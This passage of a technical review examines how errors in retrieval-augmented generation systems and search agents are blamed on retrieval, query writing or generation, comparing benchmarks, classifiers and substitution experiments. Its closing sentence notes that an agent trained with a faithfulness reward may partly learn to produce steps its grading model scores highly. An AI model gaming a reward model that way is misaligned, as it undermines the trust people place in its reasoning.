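A developer can learn much more from these ratios than from the sufficiency rule. The retriever supplied half of the gold claims, the generator used half of those, and one of the generator's errors came from a passage it should have ignored.

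The labels can still mislead. P2 is on the right subject but counts as irrelevant because its figure is wrong. If it had also mentioned Birch's plant sale, it would count as relevant, and the same mistake would fall under the other noise measure. Claim a3 counts as a hallucination, although the generator could have derived it from the two figures it had given. Ru and colleagues acknowledge that RAGChecker doesn't distinguish claims that a text contradicts from claims it doesn't mention, so the scores don't show that P1 contradicts a1.

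RAGChecker was validated on 280 pairs of answers from eight systems, with one pair in each of ten subject areas for every possible pairing of the systems. Two annotators judged each pair on a five-step scale from "significantly better" to "significantly worse". The table shows the Pearson correlation between the human preference and the difference between the two answers' automatic scores.

| Compared with the human preference | Correctness | Completeness | Overall |
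|---|---|---|---|
| The other annotator | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| RAGChecker | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Ragas, similarity to the gold answer | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Ragas, faithfulness | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

RAGChecker's scores agreed most closely with the annotators' judgements, although the Ragas similarity score had a slightly higher rank correlation on completeness. The annotators also saw critiques written by GPT-4, which may have biased them towards a model's judgements. More importantly, they judged how good the answers were, not which component had failed. The study therefore supports RAGChecker's overall scores but doesn't test its noise, hallucination or utilization ratios.

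The eight systems combined two retrievers with four generators from 2023 and 2024 and answered 4,162 questions. Replacing BM25 with a dense retriever raised context recall from 74.0% to 83.5%, but F1 rose by only 2.4 to 3.9 points. Context utilization hardly changed, staying between 55% and 61%. The largest group of wrong claims came from relevant passages and made up 26% to 37% of everything the generators wrote, while hallucinations made up 3% to 10%. Claims counted as wrong if they were missing from the gold answer, so some of them were probably true.

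Ru and colleagues then rewrote the prompt to tell the generators to make better use of the context. The generators picked up more of the right claims, raising context utilization from 59.2% to 63.7%, but they also picked up more of the wrong ones, raising the noise score from 35.4% to 38.1%.

### Replacing one part at a time

A tester can also find the cause by changing what the generator receives and measuring accuracy again. TREC's fixed-list task did part of this by giving every generator the same passages. A fuller version uses four runs on the same questions. The accuracies here are invented.

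| Run | What the generator receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Closed book | No passages | 0.30 |
| Normal | The retrieved passages | 0.62 |
| Completed | The retrieved passages plus the missing gold ones | 0.78 |
| Gold only | The gold passages and nothing else | 0.85 |

The system's accuracy is 0.38 below perfect. Adding the missing gold passages recovers 0.16, the loss due to missing evidence. Removing the other passages recovers another 0.07, the loss due to noise. The remaining 0.15 is due to the generator, which makes these errors even with exactly the right evidence. Retrieval raises accuracy by 0.32 over the closed-book run, out of a possible 0.55.

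The split depends on the order of the changes. Suppose the tester first removes the noise, leaving only the gold passages that the retriever found, and accuracy is 0.66. Adding the missing gold passages then raises it to 0.85.

| Order | Missing evidence | Noise | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add missing passages, then remove noise | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Remove noise, then add missing passages | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
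| Average of the two | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.15 |

Removing noise helps less when evidence is missing, because even a clean context then lacks what the generator needs to answer the question. The measured effect of removing noise therefore depends on whether we remove it before or after adding the missing evidence, and neither order is more correct. Averaging the effect over both orders gives its Shapley value. RAG-E uses Shapley values to measure the influence of single passages.

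The effect is extreme on a single question. Suppose the Alder and Birch answer scores 1 only if every claim is right. Adding P5 alone does not correct the $70m. Removing P2 and P3 corrects Alder's figure, but the generator may then decline to give Birch's total, which no passage contains. Then only both changes together produce the full answer, and whichever comes second gets all the credit. If the generator instead gave $50m again from memory, removing P2 would fix the answer by itself and the missed passage would get no credit.

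Several things can distort such an experiment:

- The differences are net. A gain of 0.16 could mean that 20% of the questions became right and 4% became wrong.
- The generator's 0.15 includes faulty gold answers, gold passages that don't hold the answer, and grading errors.
- The closed-book run needs a different instruction, as it did in *In RAG We Trust?*, so the comparison with the other runs is only approximate.
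- The gold-only context is shorter as well as cleaner. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) keeps the gold passage, the length and the number of passages fixed, and replaces only the strongest competing passages with weaker ones.

Banerjee and colleagues point out another difficulty in their own design. In one condition, the generator read every gold article together with 20 others, while in the other, the retriever had to search all 609 articles. Because the conditions differ in the pool of documents as well as in which component finds the evidence, the gap between them isn't a clean measure of how much retrieval lowers performance.

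A developer also can't add the missing gold passages to a live system, so the usual substitute is to retrieve more passages. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, this retrieved the gold evidence more often, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number of passages and then fell. The 0.16 is best read as an upper limit on what a better search could recover.

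Published studies usually run only some of the steps. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives the generator no passages for a MuSiQue question, then one to four gold passages, and then adds one or two distracting ones. *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025) uses a closed-book run as the lower bound and the gold passages as the upper bound, and limits the other contexts to the same number of passages as the gold context. Even with the gold passages, the generated reports scored only 64.6 and 61.8 on coverage.

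### A substitution test on current models

In *VELD-QA*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues ran a test of this kind in October 2026 on 1,452 questions about charts, tables and complex layouts in PDF documents. People wrote all the questions and marked the pages that hold the evidence. The generators saw page images instead of text passages. A partly correct answer earned half a point. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the nine models.

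| Generator | Question only | Top three retrieved pages | All pages | Gold pages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 74.9 | 79.1 | 81.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 80.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 59.4 | 56.0 | 74.0 |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 13.2 | 66.4 | 53.2 | 73.9 |

With retrieved pages, Claude Opus 5.5 fell 25.1 points short of a perfect score. Giving it the gold pages instead recovered 6.8 of those points. The other 18.3, nearly three quarters of the loss, remained even with perfect retrieval. The retriever's share of the loss is low on this test because the chart questions, a third of the dataset, use one-page documents that need no search.

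Sourati and colleagues did not run a test with the missing gold pages added to the retrieved ones, so the score gap between retrieved and gold pages combines the effects of missing evidence and noise. To separate the two, they looked at the questions for which the retriever had found every gold page. On those questions, the gap was small for GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models, which suggests that these models lost points mainly because pages were missing. The Gemini models still lost many points. They often cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

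Giving the model the whole document removes the risk that the retriever misses a relevant page, but it also gives the model all the irrelevant text. This helped the strongest models and hurt the weaker ones, so whether the change looks like an improvement can depend on the generator.

Some of the errors the experiment attributes to the generator come from difficulty reading the page. On tables from financial reports, GPT-5.4 scored 27.7% with the gold pages and 68.5% when the researchers added a hand-made transcription of the tables. Converting the tables to text before generation therefore looks more promising than switching to a model that reasons better, which a developer might try after seeing only the first score. Automatic conversion would probably help less than the hand-made transcriptions, which were specific to the evidence for each question.

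### Sorting errors into 16 types

Leung and colleagues built RAGEC, an automatic classifier that assigns each wrong answer to one of four pipeline stages and then to one of 16 error types, without rerunning the pipeline. They applied it to a pipeline that used Llama 3 8B as the generator to answer the English questions in DragonBall. The table gives the number of errors of each type before and after they improved the pipeline.

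| Stage | Error type | What goes wrong | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Overchunking | Passages are too small to make sense | 0 | 0 |
| Splitting | Underchunking | Passages are too large and mix subjects | 32 | 10 |
| Splitting | Context mismatch | The cut separates linked information | 207 | 78 |
| Retrieval | Missed retrieval | The retriever misses needed passages | 229 | 122 |
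| Retrieval | Low relevance | Passages relate only loosely to the question | 33 | 8 |
| Retrieval | Semantic drift | Passages match the words but not the intent | 0 | 0 |
| Reranking | Low recall | The reranker drops a needed passage | 53 | 28 |
| Reranking | Low precision | Irrelevant passages rank too high | 6 | 0 |
| Generation | Abstention failure | The generator should have declined | 6 | 5 |
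| Generation | Fabricated content | The answer adds unsupported information | 34 | 53 |
| Generation | Parametric overreliance | Parametric knowledge replaces the passages | 4 | 0 |
| Generation | Incomplete answer | The answer lacks important details | 17 | 26 |
| Generation | Misinterpretation | The generator misreads a passage | 178 | 164 |
| Generation | Contextual misalignment | A true answer misses the question | 14 | 8 |
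| Generation | Chronological inconsistency | The order of events is wrong | 3 | 13 |
| Generation | Numerical error | A figure or calculation is wrong | 16 | 19 |
| | **Total** | | **832** | **534** |

The classifier first has GPT-4o compare each answer with the gold answer. For each wrong answer, it then finds the gold passages by asking GPT-4o-mini ten times which ones are needed and keeping those chosen more than eight times. A series of checks, which runs backwards through the pipeline, picks the stage:

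1. If more than half of the gold passages reached the generator, the error belongs to generation. It also belongs there if no gold passages exist, since the question is then probably unanswerable.
2. Otherwise, if the reranker dropped any gold passage that the search had returned, the error belongs to reranking.
3. Otherwise, GPT-4o-mini lists the concepts in the question and looks for them in the gold passages. If it finds fewer than 80% of them, the error belongs to splitting.
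4. Anything left belongs to retrieval.

GPT-4o-mini then chooses among the types for that stage, again ten times, and the most frequent choice wins.

In the Alder and Birch case, two of the three gold passages reached the generator, so the first check assigns the error to generation. Leung and colleagues set the threshold at half because several passages may contain the same fact, and a generator may need only one of them. But P1, P4 and P5 each contain a different fact, and the check treats both situations the same way. The taxonomy also has no type that describes the $70m error well, because it leaves out faults in the collection, such as a mistaken news item.

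To validate the classifier, the researchers labelled 406 of the flagged answers by hand and confirmed 377 as wrong. RAGEC assigned the same stage as they did in 57.8% of the confirmed cases and the same error type in 40.3%.

| Stage chosen by people | RAGEC: splitting | RAGEC: retrieval | RAGEC: reranking | RAGEC: generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 49 | 13 | 5 | 10 | 77 |
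| Retrieval | 24 | 85 | 12 | 40 | 161 |
| Reranking | 6 | 8 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Generation | 4 | 21 | 6 | 62 | 93 |
| Total | 83 | 127 | 45 | 122 | 377 |

RAGEC assigned 122 errors to generation, compared with the annotators' 93. In about half of the 122 cases, the annotators chose an earlier stage, most often retrieval. The two procedures were bound to differ on answers with several faults, because the annotators picked the earliest stage that had gone wrong, while RAGEC starts with the generator and stops there if the generator had most of the evidence. The annotators' rule suits a developer who wants to repair the pipeline from the start, so RAGEC probably assigns too many errors to the generator for that purpose.

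Cohen's kappa for the stages, calculated from the table, is 0.41. Always answering "retrieval" would have matched the annotators 42.7% of the time, so RAGEC does only modestly better than a constant guess. Two alternatives did worse than RAGEC. When GPT-4o-mini was given all the information at once and asked for the error type, it matched the stage in 41.1% of cases. When asked about each stage in turn, starting with splitting, it matched 47.5% but identified no splitting errors correctly.

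For 635 of the 832 errors (76%), at least eight of the ten repetitions gave the same error type. But the chosen type matched the annotators' in only 40.3% of the confirmed cases, so many of these consistent classifications were probably wrong.

The classifier was still useful for choosing repairs. Since most splitting errors were context mismatches, Leung and colleagues split the text at sentence boundaries instead of at fixed lengths. They also returned more passages and sent more of them to the generator. Errors fell from 832 to 534, and the share of correct answers rose from 73.3% to 82.8%. The generator's share of the errors rose from 33% to 54% because errors at the earlier stages fell from 560 to 246, while the generator's own errors hardly changed, going from 272 to 288.

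Fabricated content rose from 34 cases to 53, possibly because of the extra passages or because of questions that used to fail earlier in the pipeline. The researchers changed the splitting and the number of passages together, so the case study doesn't show how much each repair contributed. They also measured the result on the same questions that had guided the changes, so it doesn't show how well the repairs would work on new questions.

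### Why the measured shares differ

Studies disagree widely about which component causes most errors. In the table, "before the generator" includes splitting, retrieval and reranking. For Sourati and colleagues, it means the part of the loss that the gold pages recovered.

| Study and system | Before the generator | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Leung and colleagues, English DragonBall, labelled by people | 75% | 25% |
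| The same test set, classified by RAGEC | 67% | 33% |
| Chinese DragonBall, classified by RAGEC | 71% | 29% |
| CLAPnq, classified by RAGEC | 24% | 76% |
| Sourati and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | 27% | 73% |

Changing only the test set can change which component appears to be at fault. Leung and colleagues used the same generator and classifier on CLAPnq, a set of natural questions about Wikipedia. Its annotators had already cut the documents into self-contained paragraphs that answer the questions, so splitting caused no errors. The reranker dropped needed passages in 378 cases on the Chinese questions, compared with 53 on the English ones.

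How the grader assigns the cause matters just as much. *Where Does Legal AI Fail?* (Kim and Lee, 2025) compared generated replies to 1,039 Korean civil complaints with government experts' replies. A grading model attributed 71 to 73% of GPT-4o's errors to misinterpreting the law and 26 to 28% to retrieval. For EXAONE 3.5, a Korean model, the retrieval share ranged from 33% to 60%, depending on the retriever and reranker.

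These shares are hard to take at face value. The grading model saw the question and the two replies but not the retrieved passages, so it had to infer retrieval errors from replies that relied on the wrong law. For more than half of the complaints, the retrievers had found none of the laws that the experts cited, even among the top 200 results. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over the complaints, checking the retrieved passages would have attributed at least half of them to retrieval. Other provisions may have been able to replace the laws the experts cited, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

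Kim and Lee also conclude that finding more of the relevant laws can make answers worse. Only four of their 36 estimates for recall among the top 200 were statistically significant, though all four linked higher recall to worse answers. The generator was given only the top 20 passages after reranking, so this recall score mostly describes passages it did not receive.

Sorting errors into more categories shrinks each category's share. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) describes a system that searches repeatedly and checks its own evidence. Generation caused 31.0% of the system's errors, and decision steps such as rewriting queries caused 36.5%. On TriviaQA, which asks about obscure facts, 47% of the failures came from retrieval.

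The choice of components to compare has a similar effect. Butler and Butler tested three retrieval models with two generators, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, on 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Changing from the best retrieval model to the next best lowered the average share of correct answers by 17.5 points, while changing the generator lowered it by 1.6. They conclude that retrieval drives performance, but the best retrieval model found the gold passage for 86% of the questions and the other two for about half, while the two generators were nearly equal in strength. They also worded the questions to share as few words as possible with the passages, which makes retrieval harder. Their company, Isaacus, makes the best retrieval model.

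Ru and colleagues found the reverse with components that differed in other ways. Changing the generator from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4 raised F1 by about eight points, more than twice the gain from switching to the better retriever.

Butler and Butler's results also show that a generator's error rate depends on the retriever too. GPT-5.2 gave unsupported answers to 3% of the questions with Isaacus's retrieval model, 13% with OpenAI's and 18% with Google's. Butler and Butler count all of these as hallucinations, although only the retriever changed.

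## How is blame assigned when the system searches several times?

Most of the tests in the last section assume that the system searches once, using the user's question. An agent writes its own queries, so what the retriever returns also depends on the model.

For the Alder and Birch question, an agent might search for Alder's debt first and Birch's second. Each search, with the passages it returns, is a step, and a run is the record of all the steps and the answer. Suppose the agent assumes, without evidence, that Birch paid off debt by selling shares, and searches for "Birch share issue 2024". The search doesn't return P5, so the sufficiency rule blames the retriever, even though the model wrote the wrong query.

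An early mistake may not show until the end. If the agent accepts $70m as Alder's cut at the first step, its later queries may all be sensible, and the error will appear only in the final comparison. A later search can also repair the mistake, such as by finding a second report that confirms the cut was $30m. Substitution tests are harder to interpret because changing the passages at one step changes the queries that follow.

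### Bad queries and bad retrieval

Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, separate the two kinds of missing evidence. Their diagnosis model reads a failed run together with the gold answer and works through these checks in order:

1. If the answer means the same as the gold answer but has different wording, it is a format error.
2. If the retrieved passages are enough to derive the gold answer, it is a reasoning error, located at the first reasoning step that goes wrong.
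3. Otherwise, the model labels each query valid or "poisoned". A valid query takes its names and facts from the question or from earlier passages, asks for something the answer needs, and is specific enough to find it.
4. If a valid query failed to bring back the evidence, it is a retriever error, located at the passages that the query returned. If not, it is a search error, located at the first poisoned query.

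Here is how the rules apply to three possible second queries, none of which returns P5.

| Second query | Basis | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Birch debt reduction 2024" | Names and date from the question | Retriever error |
| "Birch share issue 2024" | An assumption that no passage supports | Search error |
| "Birch finances" | The right company, but too vague | Search error |

The check tests where a fact came from, not whether it is true. A query about Alder's "$70m debt cut" would be valid because the figure comes from P2.

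The paper gives two rules for runs that contain both retriever and generator errors. In the main text, the earliest error determines the blame, while the detailed algorithm blames the retriever whenever any valid query failed. The two rules would give different results for an agent that first searched for the share issue, then searched properly for Birch's debt and still missed P5.

The diagnosis model is small and was trained on labels from a larger model, Qwen3.5-Plus. Of 3,131 failed runs by three agents, Qwen3.5-Plus attributed 52% to the retriever and 22% to bad queries. If those labels are right, blaming the retriever for every case of missing evidence would be wrong 30% of the time. The small model agreed with Qwen3.5-Plus on 89.1% of the retriever errors but only 62.0% of the search errors. These agreement rates measure only how well the small model reproduces Qwen3.5-Plus's labels.

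The distinction between retriever and search errors also made little difference to repairs. When Jiao and colleagues reran the repairs for 587 misdiagnosed runs using the larger model's labels, the share repaired rose only from 17.2% to 19.8%. Most of the mix-ups were between these two errors, and the repair for either one is to search again with different queries. Since the diagnosis model requires the gold answer, the method suits test sets better than live systems.

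### Answering without reading

Doctor-RAG's checks treat a passage as available once a search has returned it. But in many agents, a search returns only short snippets, and the agent has to open a passage to read the rest. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, examined 12,000 runs on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop set. With GPT-5 mini at its lowest reasoning setting, the agent answered incorrectly without opening any passage in 9.3% of the HotpotQA runs and 51.5% of the MuSiQue runs.

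Changing the software to reject any answer until the agent had read something raised accuracy by 14.9 to 19.9 points on the questions where the agent had previously skipped reading. Giving the agent the same text without making it choose a passage to read produced less than half of that gain.

Roh and Han check for unread evidence first when they classify errors, so a run can count as a reading failure even if the retriever found nothing useful. On the MuSiQue questions where the system had skipped reading, forcing it to read raised accuracy from 22.5% to 37.4%. Most answers were still wrong, so many of these runs must have had another fault.

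### Planting a fault and looking for it

Diagnoses of natural failures are hard to check because nobody knows the true cause for certain. *When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, 2026) addresses this with AgenticRAG-FP, a benchmark of failures with a known cause. The benchmark damages what the agent received at a chosen step and lets the agent continue, so its later queries respond to the damage. If the final answer is wrong, a diagnoser has to name the damaged step.

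They tested four diagnosers, all of which see the gold answer:

- The coverage method checks how much of the gold answer's wording appears in each step's passages, and names the earliest step with too little.
- A grading model reads the whole run and names the earliest step that went wrong.
- Single-step repair searches again at one step, leaves the other steps as they were, and asks for a new answer. It tries the steps in order and names the first whose repair makes the answer correct.
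- Repair and rerun does the same, but lets the agent redo everything after the repaired step.

The first experiment used three-step MuSiQue questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had answered correctly. The researchers removed a step's passages, replaced them with irrelevant ones, or added a false or outdated claim, then had the model answer again. The second experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and the researchers changed one fact in an otherwise relevant passage. The table gives the share of failed runs in which each diagnoser named the right step, with the number of failed runs in brackets.

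| Diagnoser | Damaged passages, step 1 (43) | Step 2 (36) | Step 3 (21) | Altered fact, step 1 (91) | Step 2 (51) | Step 3 (35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Grading model | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Single-step repair | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.59 | Not tested |
| Repair and rerun | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 0.92 | 0.14 | Not tested |

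The coverage method looks excellent at step 1 only because it named step 1 in 96 of the 100 failures in the first experiment. Early passages in a multi-step question rarely contain the final answer, so the method nearly always finds too little of it at the first step. Pothuru and colleagues call this method "Doctor-RAG", but it is a simple word-matching rule they adapted from that idea, so its score is not evidence about the diagnosis model that Jiao and colleagues trained.

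For facts altered at step 2, single-step repair named the right step in 30 of 51 cases and the grading model did so in 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Repair and rerun did so in only seven. A likely reason is that the researchers altered the agent's copy of the passage but not the collection. When this method repairs step 1 and lets the agent redo the rest, the agent searches again at step 2 and can retrieve the true fact. The answer is then correct, so the method wrongly names step 1 as the source of the error.

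In one example, the agent had to name the president of the country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with Indonesia. The researchers changed "East Timor" to "Chris Harrison" at step 2, and the agent finally replied that the president's name was not given. The coverage method and the repair-and-rerun method both traced the failure to step 1, the grading model to step 3, and only single-step repair to step 2.

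Often there was no failure to diagnose, because the agent still answered correctly in 82 to 84% of the first experiment's runs, whichever step was damaged. With altered facts, it recovered in about 70% of runs when the change came at step 1 or 2, but in only 27% when it came at step 3. This may be because an agent has fewer chances to recover from a late fault, but the first experiment showed no such drop, and only 48 runs had an altered fact at step 3. The agent may also have recovered in some runs by using parametric knowledge.

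These results are too limited to rank the diagnosers. The 100 failures in the first experiment come from 22, 18 and 10 base questions at the three steps, with little overlap, so a change in score between steps may reflect the different questions. In the second experiment, the two repair methods tried only two steps per run, so they could never have identified step 3. Pothuru and colleagues also had no control in which the agent resumed with nothing altered, so they can't rule out that some runs failed by chance rather than because of the planted fault.

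### One collection for every agent

A developer who wants to know which component to replace can swap components instead of diagnosing single runs. This requires a corpus that stays the same between tests. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a fixed collection of 100,195 documents for 830 hard questions from BrowseComp, OpenAI's web-search test. People checked the evidence documents for each question, 6.1 on average, and web searches supplied misleading documents on similar subjects.

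Any agent can then use any retriever on the same documents. In the table, "evidence found" is the share of evidence documents that the agent's searches returned at any point in the run. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a dense retriever. All figures are percentages.

| Agent | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, Qwen3 | Evidence found, BM25 | Evidence found, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 61.7 | 79.0 |
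| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 56.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 23.0 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 16.4 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 3.1 | 7.8 |

The better retriever helped every agent, but the choice of agent made a larger difference. Searching the same documents, BM25 returned 16.4% of the evidence to GPT-4.1 and 61.7% to GPT-5. GPT-5 searched more than twice as often and presumably wrote better queries. Recall over a whole run therefore depends on both the agent and the retriever. With each full question as a single query, even BM25's top 1,000 documents contained only 13.7% of the evidence.

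GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when it received all the evidence directly, so nearly all of its losses came from searching. The experiment doesn't separate the losses caused by GPT-4.1's queries from those caused by the retriever. Giving GPT-4.1 the documents that GPT-5's queries had returned would be one way to do so.

The search tool also caused some failures that were not the fault of the retriever or the generator. It showed only the first 512 tokens of each document, and for 13.5% of the questions, every document with the answer had it only after that point. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its accuracy with the dense retriever rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

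Later work on the same collection shows that accuracy depends heavily on how the agent retrieves documents. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) tuned BM25, a word-matching method, and let the agent look further down the results, which raised GPT-5's accuracy from 58.3% to 74.6%. GPT-5.5 reached 83.1% with the same method. The 58.3% baseline differs from the original 55.9%, perhaps because the grading changed. Chen, Ma and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the grading model, while the official protocol described in *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) uses Qwen3-32B.

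*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the retriever with an agent that searched the raw files using command-line tools such as grep, which finds exact strings. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, accuracy rose from 69.0% with the dense retriever to 80.0%. The command-line agent correctly answered 176 questions that the agent with the retriever did not. The agent with the retriever had found none of the gold documents for 34 of these questions, some for 83, and all for 59. Under a rule that only checks whether the evidence was retrieved, those 59 failures would be attributed to the model, yet the same model answered the questions correctly once it could search inside the documents.

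*AtlasNav* (2026) scores the evidence that an agent misses at each stage of a search. For GPT-5.6 Luna with command-line search, the score for missed evidence was 6.8% at getting a document to appear in the results, 12.9% at opening it and 16.0% at locating the relevant part.

Command-line search did much worse in larger collections. On a sample of 100 questions, accuracy fell by 13.6 points when Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents, and dropped to 37.5% at 400,000.

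*CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 423 questions from four test sets, including BrowseComp-Plus and HotpotQA, with a collection of 553 million documents that was not built around them. On the 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 85.0% with search and 52.5% without it. On HotpotQA, search raised its score only from 89.7% to 94.6%.

A strong agent can therefore score well without finding much evidence. On Total Recall QA, one of the four sets, the small model Qwen 3.5 9B found evidence for 85.8% of the reasoning steps and answered 57.4% of the questions correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol found evidence for only 79.7% of the steps but answered 94.1% of the questions correctly, and it scored 86.8% closed-book.

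When the researchers gave GPT-6.1 Sol the supporting documents for the 34 questions it had missed across the four sets, it answered 32 correctly. This is another substitution test, and it shows that the model can answer from good evidence. But as Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues point out, the model may have had some of that evidence in the original run and reasoned badly about it. Each question was also run only once, so a second attempt might have fixed some of the errors without the supplied documents.

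### Whether each step follows from the one before

A run can also contain bad steps and still end in a correct answer, which none of these accuracy scores would reveal. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, score three links in a run whose model writes out its reasoning:

- Think–search: does the query follow from the reasoning just before it?
- Information–think: does the reasoning after a search use what the search returned?
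- Think–answer: does the last piece of reasoning support the answer?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the first two links, and a text search checked whether the answer appeared in the last piece of reasoning. The table gives HotpotQA results, in per cent, for agents already trained to search, mainly by rewarding correct final answers.

| Agent | Correct answers | Think–search | Information–think | Think–answer |
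|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 7B | 43.3 | 81.7 | 56.4 | 77.4 |
| Search-R1 7B, with a reward for format | 43.6 | 82.7 | 23.6 | 12.2 |
| ReSearch 7B | 40.6 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 |
| DeSA 7B | 42.4 | 25.6 | 16.0 | 48.5 |

The agents are almost equally accurate, but their scores for the links differ widely. The version of Search-R1 with a format reward often went straight from one search to the next without commenting on the passages. It also tended to keep searching until it ran out of turns and had to answer, so its last piece of reasoning often didn't contain the answer.

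A low information–think score shows that the written reasoning didn't use the passages, but the model may still have used them without saying so. Citations have a similar problem, because the text alone doesn't show which passage the model relied on.

A search step can also score highly despite an error. If an agent writes that Birch must have sold shares and then searches for "Birch share issue 2024", the query follows from its reasoning, so the think–search link gets full marks. Doctor-RAG would call the same query poisoned, because the assumption behind it has no source. To catch this fault, a tester has to check the reasoning against the passages as well as the query against the reasoning.

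Zhou, Feng and colleagues also used the scores in training. Their method, VERITAS, adds a reward for faithful steps to the reward for correct answers. With a reward for the information–think link, Search-R1's average score for that link over seven test sets rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and its accuracy from 43.1% to 44.7%. When they applied the reward from the start of training instead of phasing it in, the link score reached 76.6%, but accuracy was only 43.3%. The small grading model that supplied the reward also scored the results, so the agent may partly have learned to produce steps that this model scores highly.
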